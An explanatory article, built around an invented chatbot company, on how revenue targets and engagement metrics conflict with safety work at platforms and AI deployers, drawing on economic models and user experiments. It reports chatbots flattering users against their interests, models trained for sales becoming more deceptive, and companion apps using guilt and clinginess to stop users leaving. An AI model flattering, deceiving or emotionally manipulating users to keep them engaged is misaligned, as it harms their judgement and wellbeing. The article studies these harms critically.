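# When a deployer profits from the harm its safety team is meant to reduce

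## How revenue goals and safety work meet inside a company

Companies that run social platforms and AI chatbots employ staff to reduce harms from their products, such as scams, compulsive use, manipulation, fake accounts, and chatbots that flatter people into bad decisions. Some of these harms also bring in money or raise the metrics that managers and investors watch. The company then has a conflict of interest, which tends to appear in ordinary product decisions.

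Acme, an invented company, offers a free chatbot that carries ads. To test a new version, its engineers give it to 100,000 randomly chosen users for a week, leave another 100,000 on the old one, and compare the two groups. This is called an A/B test. On an average day, 50,000 people in the old group open the app, compared with 50,500 in the new group, an increase of 1%. The old group makes 10 complaints of harm and the new group makes 11, an increase of 10%. Someone at Acme has to decide whether to give everyone the new version.

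Acme is a deployer, meaning it puts a product or AI model in front of users and earns money from its use. Its safety team is the staff who read the complaints and try to reduce them. Platforms usually call such staff "integrity" or "trust and safety", and AI companies call them "safety systems", "safeguards" or "model behaviour". Engagement metrics, such as daily users, time spent and messages sent, measure how much people use a product. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month.

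Suppose the new version does better because it agrees with people more. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term AI sycophancy for a model that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". In a chatbot, that means agreeing with and flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Acme's engineers could have caused this without intending to. They trained the model with a reward signal, a score that makes a model more likely to repeat highly rated responses. Part of that score came from users' thumbs-up clicks, and people click thumbs-up on praise. Some of Acme's users also treat the product as a friend or partner, which makes it a companion chatbot for them.

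The size of the test already favours the launch. With groups this large, a gap of 500 daily users is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but a gap of one complaint is well within chance. Acme would need about eighty times as many people in the test to be reasonably sure of a 10% rise in complaints this rare. So the manager sees a fairly solid gain and a harm that looks like noise, even if both are real.

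### What companies earn and what they count

Advertising is the easiest business to follow. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion second-quarter revenue from ads, about 98%. Ad revenue is the number of ads shown times the average price. That quarter the number rose 14% and the price 12%, which roughly accounts for the 27% growth in ad revenue that Meta reported. Daily users grew only 3%, so the average user saw about 11% more ads, either by spending more time on the apps or by seeing more ads per minute. Acme's 1% would be worth nearly $600 million a quarter to Meta if the extra users brought in as much as existing ones, though they probably wouldn't.

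Harm can also cost a company money. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health. But such a charge comes well after the product decisions that led to it, while engagement metrics change within days.

OpenAI's income is more mixed. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists consumer subscriptions, business products, usage fees and advertising. Advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, only two or three per cent of revenue based on the $10 billion quarter reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's losses matter as much as its revenue, because a company that loses money needs investors who believe in its growth. Drawing on interviews with more than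 40 current and former employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described heavy pressure to justify the company's valuation by continually raising the number of people who use ChatGPT and pay for it.

Managers feel that pressure through targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, pointed all staff to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

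In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It does track returning users, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". When it announced ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A company can keep that promise and still have Acme's problem, because retention figures don't distinguish people who come back for good answers from people who come back for flattering ones. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who quit OpenAI, went further, arguing in remarks reported by Gizmodo that the company's business model "creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

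Executives' pay can strengthen the incentive to put revenue ahead of safety. Meta (2026) told shareholders in the proxy statement for its annual meeting that revenue is its selected measure for comparing pay with performance. Its top executives have a target bonus of twice their base pay, except Mark Zuckerberg, who takes no bonus. They could also earn nearly $1 billion each if the company meets goals on the way to a $9 trillion valuation, according to Zillman (2026) in *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals*. Shareholder critics want pay to depend on safety as well. In *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation*, Proxy Impact (2026) argued for studying such a link and warned that a safer redesign could reduce engagement and weaken ad targeting.

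### What the safety team does and whom it answers to

At a platform, some safety staff write the rules, others review posts and accounts against them, and engineers build the tools for both. What these teams focus on depends on the business. *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, traces Google's teams largely to the fight against people gaming its search rankings, and those of marketplaces such as Amazon to fraudulent listings.

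Much of the safety work at an AI company concerns the model's own behavior. A harm can go unaddressed simply because no one is assigned to look for it. In 2025, OpenAI had a safety systems group, a Model Behavior team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and an investigations team. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when the first reports of disturbing conversations came in, the investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

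A safety team's influence depends partly on its place in the hierarchy. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* compares a central team with staff embedded in each product unit. A central team has a single leader who can argue independently at high-level meetings, but colleagues may see it as a cost and an obstacle and leave it out of early discussions. Embedded staff hear about new products sooner, but they report to business heads, which gives them a reason to go along with decisions that serve only growth and profit.

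The leader of a central safety team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. Reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority. Under the chief operating officer, safety may give way when it conflicts with revenue. Under the chief legal officer, the team may focus on compliance and have little direct say over new products. These are practitioners' generalisations, not measured effects. UK government research found that safety staff struggle to demonstrate their value internally, but that companies increasingly involve them early in product development.

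### The steps of a launch decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company releases an update to ChatGPT, and Acme's process would look much the same. Engineers train several candidate models and test them offline, without live users, on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts then talk to each candidate in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations cover misuse and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, staff also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and red teams (people who try to make the model fail) look for weaknesses. A small A/B test then collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Finally, someone weighs the results and signs off, though OpenAI's account does not identify which person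 or committee.

The vibe check can come after the A/B test, as it did for a 2025 update that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. The order matters because an expert who objects at that stage is objecting to a version that has already done well in the test.

Some tests also carry more weight than others. A test or objection is launch-blocking if it stops a release until someone resolves it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. That April, it released a GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease and withdrew it within days. It then promised to make behaviour problems launch-blocking. At Acme, the safety team's power depends on whether complaints are launch-blocking. If they are, the team can hold the release until someone explains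 the eleventh complaint. If they are only one input to the decision, the team has to argue that they outweigh a 1% gain.

### Three ways harm can pay

Fraudsters pay the platform to run scam ads, so removing one gives up a sum that the finance department can look up. Safety staff may propose advertiser verification, an identity check that advertisers must pass before their ads run. This also reduces revenue, because scammers stop paying and some honest advertisers give up at the extra paperwork. Since these losses are easy to see, management can cap them with a revenue guardrail, a limit on how much revenue the safety team's actions may cost the company. Leaked documents about scam ads at Meta concern this sort of trade-off.

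Flattery affects revenue less directly. Acme sells ads and perhaps subscriptions, and flattered users may return more often and see more ads. Each step is uncertain, and managers can sincerely believe that revenue rose because the product got better. They may be right about most of the gain, in which case engineers could remove the flattery and keep much of the revenue. Harm and revenue are harder to separate in companion chatbots, because customers may be paying for the attachment that worries the safety team. A former OpenAI safety researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika, a companion app, began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

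Fake accounts can help a company even if they never buy anything, because they inflate a number that investors watch. Meta lists daily active people first among the operating figures in its quarterly results, and refers readers to a separate discussion of the limits of such counts. A platform that purges fake accounts may have to report a smaller audience even if it loses no real customers. The harm from fake accounts extends beyond users to the investors and advertisers who rely on the count. The three situations can overlap, as when a scammer uses fake accounts to place ads.

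### How a conflict can end

Acme's safety team might prevail and delay the release until engineers have dealt with the flattery. The company might weaken the team's proposal and ship the flattering version with a pop-up that suggests a break. Management might overrule the team and ship the version unchanged. Or it might dissolve the team, leaving nobody to count complaints about the next version. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes technology companies firing trust and safety staff after the largest platforms had spent years building teams of hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a team has been dissolved or reorganised, with its members moved into product units.

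Any of these outcomes may later be reversed. In 2020, some OpenAI staff argued that letting Replika use the company's models was risky. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025, it was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT itself. The team that loses may also have been wrong. In Acme's case, the extra complaint might really have been due to chance.

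A company that wants different outcomes can promise to take complaints more seriously or adopt a structural remedy, which changes who decides, who pays or who checks. For example, Acme could give its head of safety a veto over releases. A court can also impose terms through a consent judgment, which is a settlement that the court enters as its order and can enforce.

There are several kinds of evidence about how real conflicts between revenue and safety end, each with different weaknesses. In a natural experiment, for example, researchers can compare what happened before and after a change such as a new law or the disbanding of a team.

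| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When a profit-seeking company would tolerate a harm | How often those conditions hold |
| Controlled experiments | Whether flattery or manipulation makes people return | What managers knew, or how they chose |
| A company's own account | The steps and mistakes it admits | What it left out |
| Leaked documents | What staff measured and proposed at the time | Whether the leaked pages are typical, or became policy |
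| Court records | Internal files and sworn testimony | A balanced selection, since each side picks its exhibits |
| Team histories and interviews | Who left, and how staff understood their work | Management's motives, or the views of those who stayed silent |
| Natural experiments | What changed after a law or a disbanding | The cause, if other things changed at the same time |
| Tests in other industries | Whether a checker's independence alters its findings | Whether the result carries over to platforms and chatbots |

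Most of the evidence from inside companies is also biased towards conflicts that safety teams lost. When a safety team wins quietly in a meeting, no leak, lawsuit or public apology follows. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show how often safety teams lose.

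## Why the conflict arises, in theory

Acme could choose the flattering version even if its managers care about complaints. In several economic models, people who value safety still end up with too little of it, and the models define the conditions for this precisely enough that later evidence can prove them wrong.

### A worker with two tasks

If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this familiar worry into a model of an employer and a worker who has several tasks. At Acme, the tasks could be growth, which an A/B test measures within a week, and safety, which nobody measures well.

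Let g be the effort a product manager puts into growth, and s the effort they put into safety. Acme gains B(g, s) from this effort, and the manager bears a burden C(g, s) in time and tiredness. Acme can't observe effort, only a growth figure x, which equals g plus random noise. It pays a wage of αx + β, where α is a bonus for each unit of measured growth and β is a fixed salary. The manager chooses g and s to maximize pay minus C(g, s).

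In the simplest case, how tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, so the cost is C(g + s). Suppose the manager will happily work 40 hours a week for the salary alone. With no bonus, the manager doesn't mind how the hours are split, so Acme can ask for 25 on growth and 15 on safety. Now Acme adds a bonus worth $10 for each hour of growth work. Moving an hour from safety to growth earns the manager $10 and takes no extra effort. The manager therefore spends all 40 hours on growth, plus some overtime, even though nobody at Acme decided to neglect safety.

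If the product is worthless without some effort on the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, as Holmstrom and Milgrom prove, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In a milder case, each extra unit of growth effort displaces only k units of safety effort. With a perfectly accurate growth figure, the best bonus is then

α = (value of a unit of growth effort) − k × (value of a unit of safety effort).

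If those values are $10 and $30, the bonus should be $4 when k is one-fifth and zero when k is one-third. Noise in the growth figure moves the bonus closer to zero, because a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for an unpredictable wage.

Dividing the work between employees can also help. In the same model, an employer with two workers does best to give one the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure tasks, with strong bonuses only for the second. This is an argument for a separate safety team on fixed pay, and against placing safety staff under business heads with growth targets. But some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, and Acme's engineers produce the flattery in the same training that makes the chatbot useful.

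The same model applies to training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a reward signal as a bonus scheme that covers only some of the tasks, and concludes that designers should sometimes leave out an outcome they could easily measure. For Acme, that might mean dropping thumbs-up clicks from the reward. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training language models to win over customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

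In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer values both tasks but has trouble measuring one. That assumption is generous to a deployer, because much of the harm from a platform or chatbot falls on users and strangers. If the company doesn't bear that harm, better measurement alone won't change what it does. Scam ads illustrate this well, since both the revenue and the damage can be measured in dollars.

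### When a company blocks an ad

Suppose an ad will earn the company r, and its software estimates a probability p that the ad is fraudulent. Each fraudulent ad shown costs the company L in fines, refunds and lost users. Showing the ad earns r − p × L on average, and blocking it earns nothing. The company therefore blocks the ad when p × L > r, so its threshold for p is r/L.

If r is $100 and L is $105, the company blocks an ad only when it is more than about 95% certain of fraud. An ad with a 50% chance of being a scam still makes the company $47.50 on average. If the company has to repay a victim's $1,000 loss, L becomes $1,000 and the threshold drops to 10%. The same ad then loses the company $400 on average. If L is below $100, the company never blocks an ad, however certain it is of fraud.

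Raising the price for suspicious advertisers may deter some scammers, but it doesn't remove the problem. At $104 an ad, the threshold for blocking rises from 95% to 99%, because blocking loses the company more money.

A high threshold can also have a respectable explanation. Blocking an honest advertiser costs the company more than one ad, since the advertiser may complain, appeal or take its future business elsewhere. Call this extra cost W. It arises only when the ad is honest, which has probability 1 − p, so the company blocks when p × L > r + (1 − p) × W. The threshold becomes

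(r + W) / (L + W).

With W = $500, a company that repays victims in full should block above 40%, not 10%. For 95% to be the right threshold, W would have to be $17,000. It could be that high for a large, regular advertiser, but hardly for a new account buying a single $100 ad. *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (Uren, 2025) puts Meta's threshold for banning advertisers at 95%. That figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the company was protecting revenue or honest customers. To tell, one would need estimates of L and W, ideally for different sizes of advertiser.

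The calculation should also include honest sellers' losses. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs penalties for AI agents that write product listings. It scores each penalty on measures that include the share of buyers misled by false listings and the share of sales that truthful sellers lose to false complaints.

### When a fine becomes a cost of business

Part of L is uncertain, because regulators don't catch everything. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. If q is the chance of conviction, F the penalty and Y the income from the offence, the offender's expected utility is q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. Someone who is neutral about risk would simply compare the gain with the expected penalty,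 q × F.

Suppose a practice earns a company $80 million and carries a possible fine of $1 billion. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $100 million and the practice doesn't pay. With a 5% chance, the expected fine is $50 million, so the company can carry on and treat the occasional fine as a cost of business. Delay has a similar effect. If the fine comes five years later and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, even the 10% chance amounts to only about $62 million today. The fine would then have to be nearly $1.3 billion to deter the practice.

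For a risk-neutral offender, doubling the chance of being caught deters as much as doubling the penalty. Governments might prefer larger penalties because investigators cost money, but Becker noted that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict. He added in a later lecture that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people, an error similar to blocking an honest advertiser. A fine for each ad, as in Taiwan, avoids some of these problems by raising L directly instead of relying on one enormous case.

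The calculation treats a company as a single person, but the manager who makes the decision may collect this year's bonus and leave before shareholders pay the fine. Even a penalty that exceeds the company's gain may not deter that manager. But some managers obey the law because they think they should, and Becker's model allows for this by letting people differ in their willingness to offend.

### Why one company may not stop alone

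Even a company that would like to give up a harmful feature has to think about its rivals. Suppose Acme competes with Bolt, another invented company, for a fixed amount of users' time, worth $100 million in ad revenue. Either can spend $5 million on a feature that makes its app harder to stop using. If only one does, it takes $10 million of that revenue from the other.

| | Bolt leaves the feature out | Bolt adds the feature |
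|---|---|---|
| **Acme leaves the feature out** | Acme $50m, Bolt $50m | Acme $40m, Bolt $55m |
| **Acme adds the feature** | Acme $55m, Bolt $40m | Acme $45m, Bolt $45m |

Acme and Bolt each earn $5 million more by adding the feature, whatever the other does. So both add it and make $45 million each, when they could have made $50 million each if both had left it out. Both would gain from a rule against the feature that bound them equally, but a company that adopted the rule alone would make only $40 million.

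Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, work out when this happens. In their model, making a service more addictive lowers the benefit of joining it but raises the value of each additional minute once someone has joined. If users have little time to spare, addictive design mostly shifts their time between platforms, and more competition makes services worse. When addictive features are also costly to build, platforms can end up in the trap in the table. If users have plenty of time, competition helps, because a monopolist can make its service very addictive without driving people away, while a platform with rivals has to offer something better to get them to join.

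So a company's support for a common rule depends on whether addictive features take time from rivals or from sleep, work and friends. In the second case, the platforms may earn more together, and none has a commercial reason to want the rule.

The conflict also depends on how a company charges. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that earn only a fixed price, regardless of time spent, choose zero addictiveness. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) finds that a subscription platform always benefits from better technology for removing extreme posts. An advertising platform may not, because its revenue depends on the number of users, not on how much each would pay for a more pleasant service. Neither model fits companion chatbots very well, since attachment may be what their subscribers pay for.

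AI companies now talk about something like a common rule. In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading companies were proposing more independent oversight and seeking a slowdown, while multi-trillion-dollar valuations pushed them to outpace one another. One would expect this from the table, but also from companies that want credit for supporting a rule they think nobody will pass.

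### Whether trust is good business

The argument so far assumes that harm is profitable. The opposing view is that a company that hurts its users eventually loses them, so over a long enough period profit and safety require the same decisions.

Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a firm keeps its promises without a court's help if the future profit it would lose by cheating is greater than what it would gain. Suppose a customer brings in $10 of profit every year, starting next year, and the company discounts at 10%. That customer is worth $100 today, so the company loses money by cheating them out of $60 if they notice and leave. If only half of cheated customers do, the average loss is $50 and cheating pays. It also pays for a manager who counts only the next three years of profit, because the customer is then worth about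 $25.

The best case for trusting such a deployer comes from Google. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. They ran an ordinary A/B test for a long time, then gave both groups the same version, so any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. The effect was strong on smartphones. Although a short test would have favoured more ads, Google cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

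That is evidence that a company can earn more by looking further ahead. But the conditions were favourable, because users could see the bad ads and responded by clicking less on the ads Google was selling. A person who loses savings to a scam might never connect the loss with the platform that showed the ad, and a person who enjoys flattery might not count it as harm. Rogerson (1981) observed in *Legal Remedies and Reputation as Solutions to Moral Hazard in Contracting* that buyers can misjudge quality even after they have used a product.

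In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) model how much a chatbot can mislead users who are alert but can't check what it tells them. The developer trains an emotional support chatbot to keep people talking. The chatbot tells each user whether they need support, and the user stays only if the chance that they need it then seems high enough. Suppose the user initially thinks that chance is 30% and will stay if it reaches 50%. The most profitable chatbot correctly tells everyone who needs support that they need it, and wrongly tells 43% of the others the same. It keeps users talking 60% of the time, compared with 30% for an honest chatbot. If users can judge their own mood correctly 70% of the time, the share of people without a need for support that it can mislead falls to 18%.

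Users in this model know the chatbot's policy, and this knowledge limits the deception but does not end it. On average, they are no worse off than they would be without a chatbot, so they have no reason to leave, even though an honest chatbot would serve them better.

In simulations from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspected flattery could still spiral into false beliefs, but they quickly grew sceptical of a chatbot that flattered too much. Moderate flattery may therefore be harder to notice than heavy flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes real users who saw flattery as a deliberate way to keep them engaged, and some who stopped using AI for emotional matters.

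Trust can also limit a harm without removing it. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale and rates sellers good or bad. If it recognises most but not all honest sellers, its revenue rises as more dishonest sellers receive good ratings, until buyers stop buying and revenue falls to zero. With one set of the paper's values, and 90% of honest sellers correctly rated, this happens when about 42% of dishonest sellers have good ratings. A marketplace that can set its own commission may earn more by investing in accuracy, because honest sellers will pay a high commission only if the ratings distinguish them from dishonest ones.

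Even users who notice the harm may be unable to leave. Someone whose friends are all on one network has to persuade them to move too, and someone who leaves a companion chatbot may lose a relationship. Finally, managers have to wait for the results. Google's long studies usually took about three months, roughly as long as ChatGPT's staff had in October 2025 to meet the year-end target for daily users. Some harms take longer than that to appear, so a manager with such a target can miss it by making a decision that pays off only the next year.

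### Predictions

If these models describe real companies, the following should hold:

1. Users should rate a flattering chatbot more highly or return to it more often, at least for as long as a typical product test lasts. If they return less, most of Acme's problem disappears.
2. Managers should approve safety measures that cost little, and cap or delay those with a visible cost in revenue. Internal documents showing expensive measures approved without outside pressure would count against this.
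3. Companies should block suspected scams at lower levels of certainty once they have to repay victims or expect larger fines. If they don't, the cost of blocking honest advertisers is probably the better explanation for high thresholds.
4. Safety staff should win more disputes when their pay and their bosses don't depend on growth. Outside checkers should find more problems when the company they check neither chooses nor pays them.
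5. Companies should give up profitable features more readily under a rule that binds their rivals too. Limits they adopt alone should weaken when a competitor gains ground.
6. Companies should fix harms that users notice and dislike faster than harms that users enjoy or discover months later. Equal speed on both would be good evidence for the view that trust is good business.

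## Experiments on whether flattery and manipulation keep users, and whether models learn them

Acme's A/B test doesn't show whether people came back for the flattery or for better answers. Researchers can separate the two by varying only how much a chatbot flatters.

### A single conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some, chosen at random, got a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Compared with the rest, they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions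 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

The rest, however, had talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the 13% could reflect pleasure at the praise, irritation at the condemnation, or both. Few companies would release such a chatbot, and Acme has to choose instead between more and less flattering versions of an ordinary one.

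Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to that choice. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one gently flattering and one strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get comments on an email they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but rated the two flattering versions no higher than the default. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

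One explanation is that the default version already flatters people about as much as they like. It agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that 11 widely used models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit posts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. If this explanation is right, Acme would gain nothing by adding flattery and would lose approval by removing it. But the evidence that more flattery wouldn't help is weak, because each version had only about 50 users in each of Naveed and Fain's two studies, which could easily have missed small differences.

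Flattery can also put people off. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that compliments raised trust in a chatbot. But when a complimentary chatbot also adjusted its opinions to match the user's, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that some ChatGPT users on Reddit test it for flattery, for instance by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it will praise them. About 9.5% of the discussion the researchers collected expressed serious concern about flattery. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the researchers searched for posts on the subject and people with a complaint have more reason to post.

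### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people in all. Their main comparison was a neutral chatbot that offered several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. A second pass through the model removed any leftover praise.

In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want from either a chatbot or someone close to them. They wanted much more understanding and recognition from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the flattering or the neutral chatbot. The flattering one scored higher on understanding and recognition, which people usually want from friends, but no higher on practical advice. The largest gap, for recognition, was 0.73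 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 70% of the time.

In the third study, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot about a problem, then said how they expected a talk about the same problem to go with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood. They also felt less need to talk about the problem further. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

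In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations on topics the researchers picked, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some damage. The flattered group's preference for taking personal problems to friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. Their satisfaction with real-life social contact was also lower, at 5.51 against 5.70. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no different. A drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction is hard to notice in one person, but it might matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts.

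In the fifth study, each of 500 participants had three exchanges with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was picked by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

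That result suggests flattery could help Acme's sales, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. Nearly half of the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, even for personal problems, where flattery probably appeals most. They also had only three exchanges, too few for anyone to tire of flattery. But the three-week study gives some reason to doubt that people would have tired of it soon, because its participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, even though it remembered nothing between conversations.

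### When the user says goodbye

Companion chatbots can also influence people who have already decided to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of chat logs, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

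To find out how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot, and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates ranging from 14% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

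The audit doesn't show that any company ordered these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and a clingy character may be what its author intended. One wellness app also isn't enough to show that a different business model would solve the problem.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly varied its reply. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

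| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Line about grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

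All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but that multiple is so high because people who got an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic lengthened the whole session by about 9%, which is still a large effect for one sentence.

They also asked participants how curious, guilty or angry the reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the conversation. For each feeling, they checked whether the reply had changed it and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more. The hint of one more thing to say made people more curious, and more curious people stayed longer or wrote more. All five tactics made people angrier, and angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but were not found to stay longer, as one would expect if they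 sent a complaint and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. A repeat with 1,160 people again found that the hint made them more curious without raising their enjoyment, whether they had been talking for five minutes or 15.

The evidence for why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that they stayed. The researchers randomized the replies but not participants' feelings, which participants reported only after they had left. Someone who stayed might have concluded afterwards that they had been curious.

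An engagement metric would count much of users' resistance to manipulative replies as success, because each objection is another message sent. In three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Some people were polite, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. Others called the chatbot a weirdo or asked whether it was threatening them.

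The figures on quitting partly support the view that companies profit from keeping users' trust. People who read the line about grabbing an arm, or the plea not to leave, were much more inclined to quit the app. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not raise their intention to quit. A company that tested all five replies and tracked both how long people stayed and whether they intended to quit would drop the crude replies and keep the hint.

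### Heavy use and loneliness

Spending more time with a chatbot is not harmful in itself. To study how daily use affects people, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

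People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The experiment randomised other things but not how long people talked, so this finding is a correlation. Loneliness may have led people to talk longer, rather than the other way round. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then becomes lonelier and talks to ChatGPT more as a result. To test whether longer use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to randomise time spent too, for example by giving some participants a daily limit.

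Surveys have the same difficulty. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users of companion apps had smaller social circles. They might have been seeing less of their friends because of the chatbot, or they might have turned to it because they had few friends.

In the OpenAI and MIT study, average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The declines are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every participant used one. Holidays or the season could have caused both declines.

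The randomised part of the study is more informative about engagement. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, so a more expressive design does increase use. It didn't clearly do harm, since people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the voice itself changed how long people talked. Someone who typed for five minutes may have been keener on chatbots to begin with than someone who talked for five minutes.

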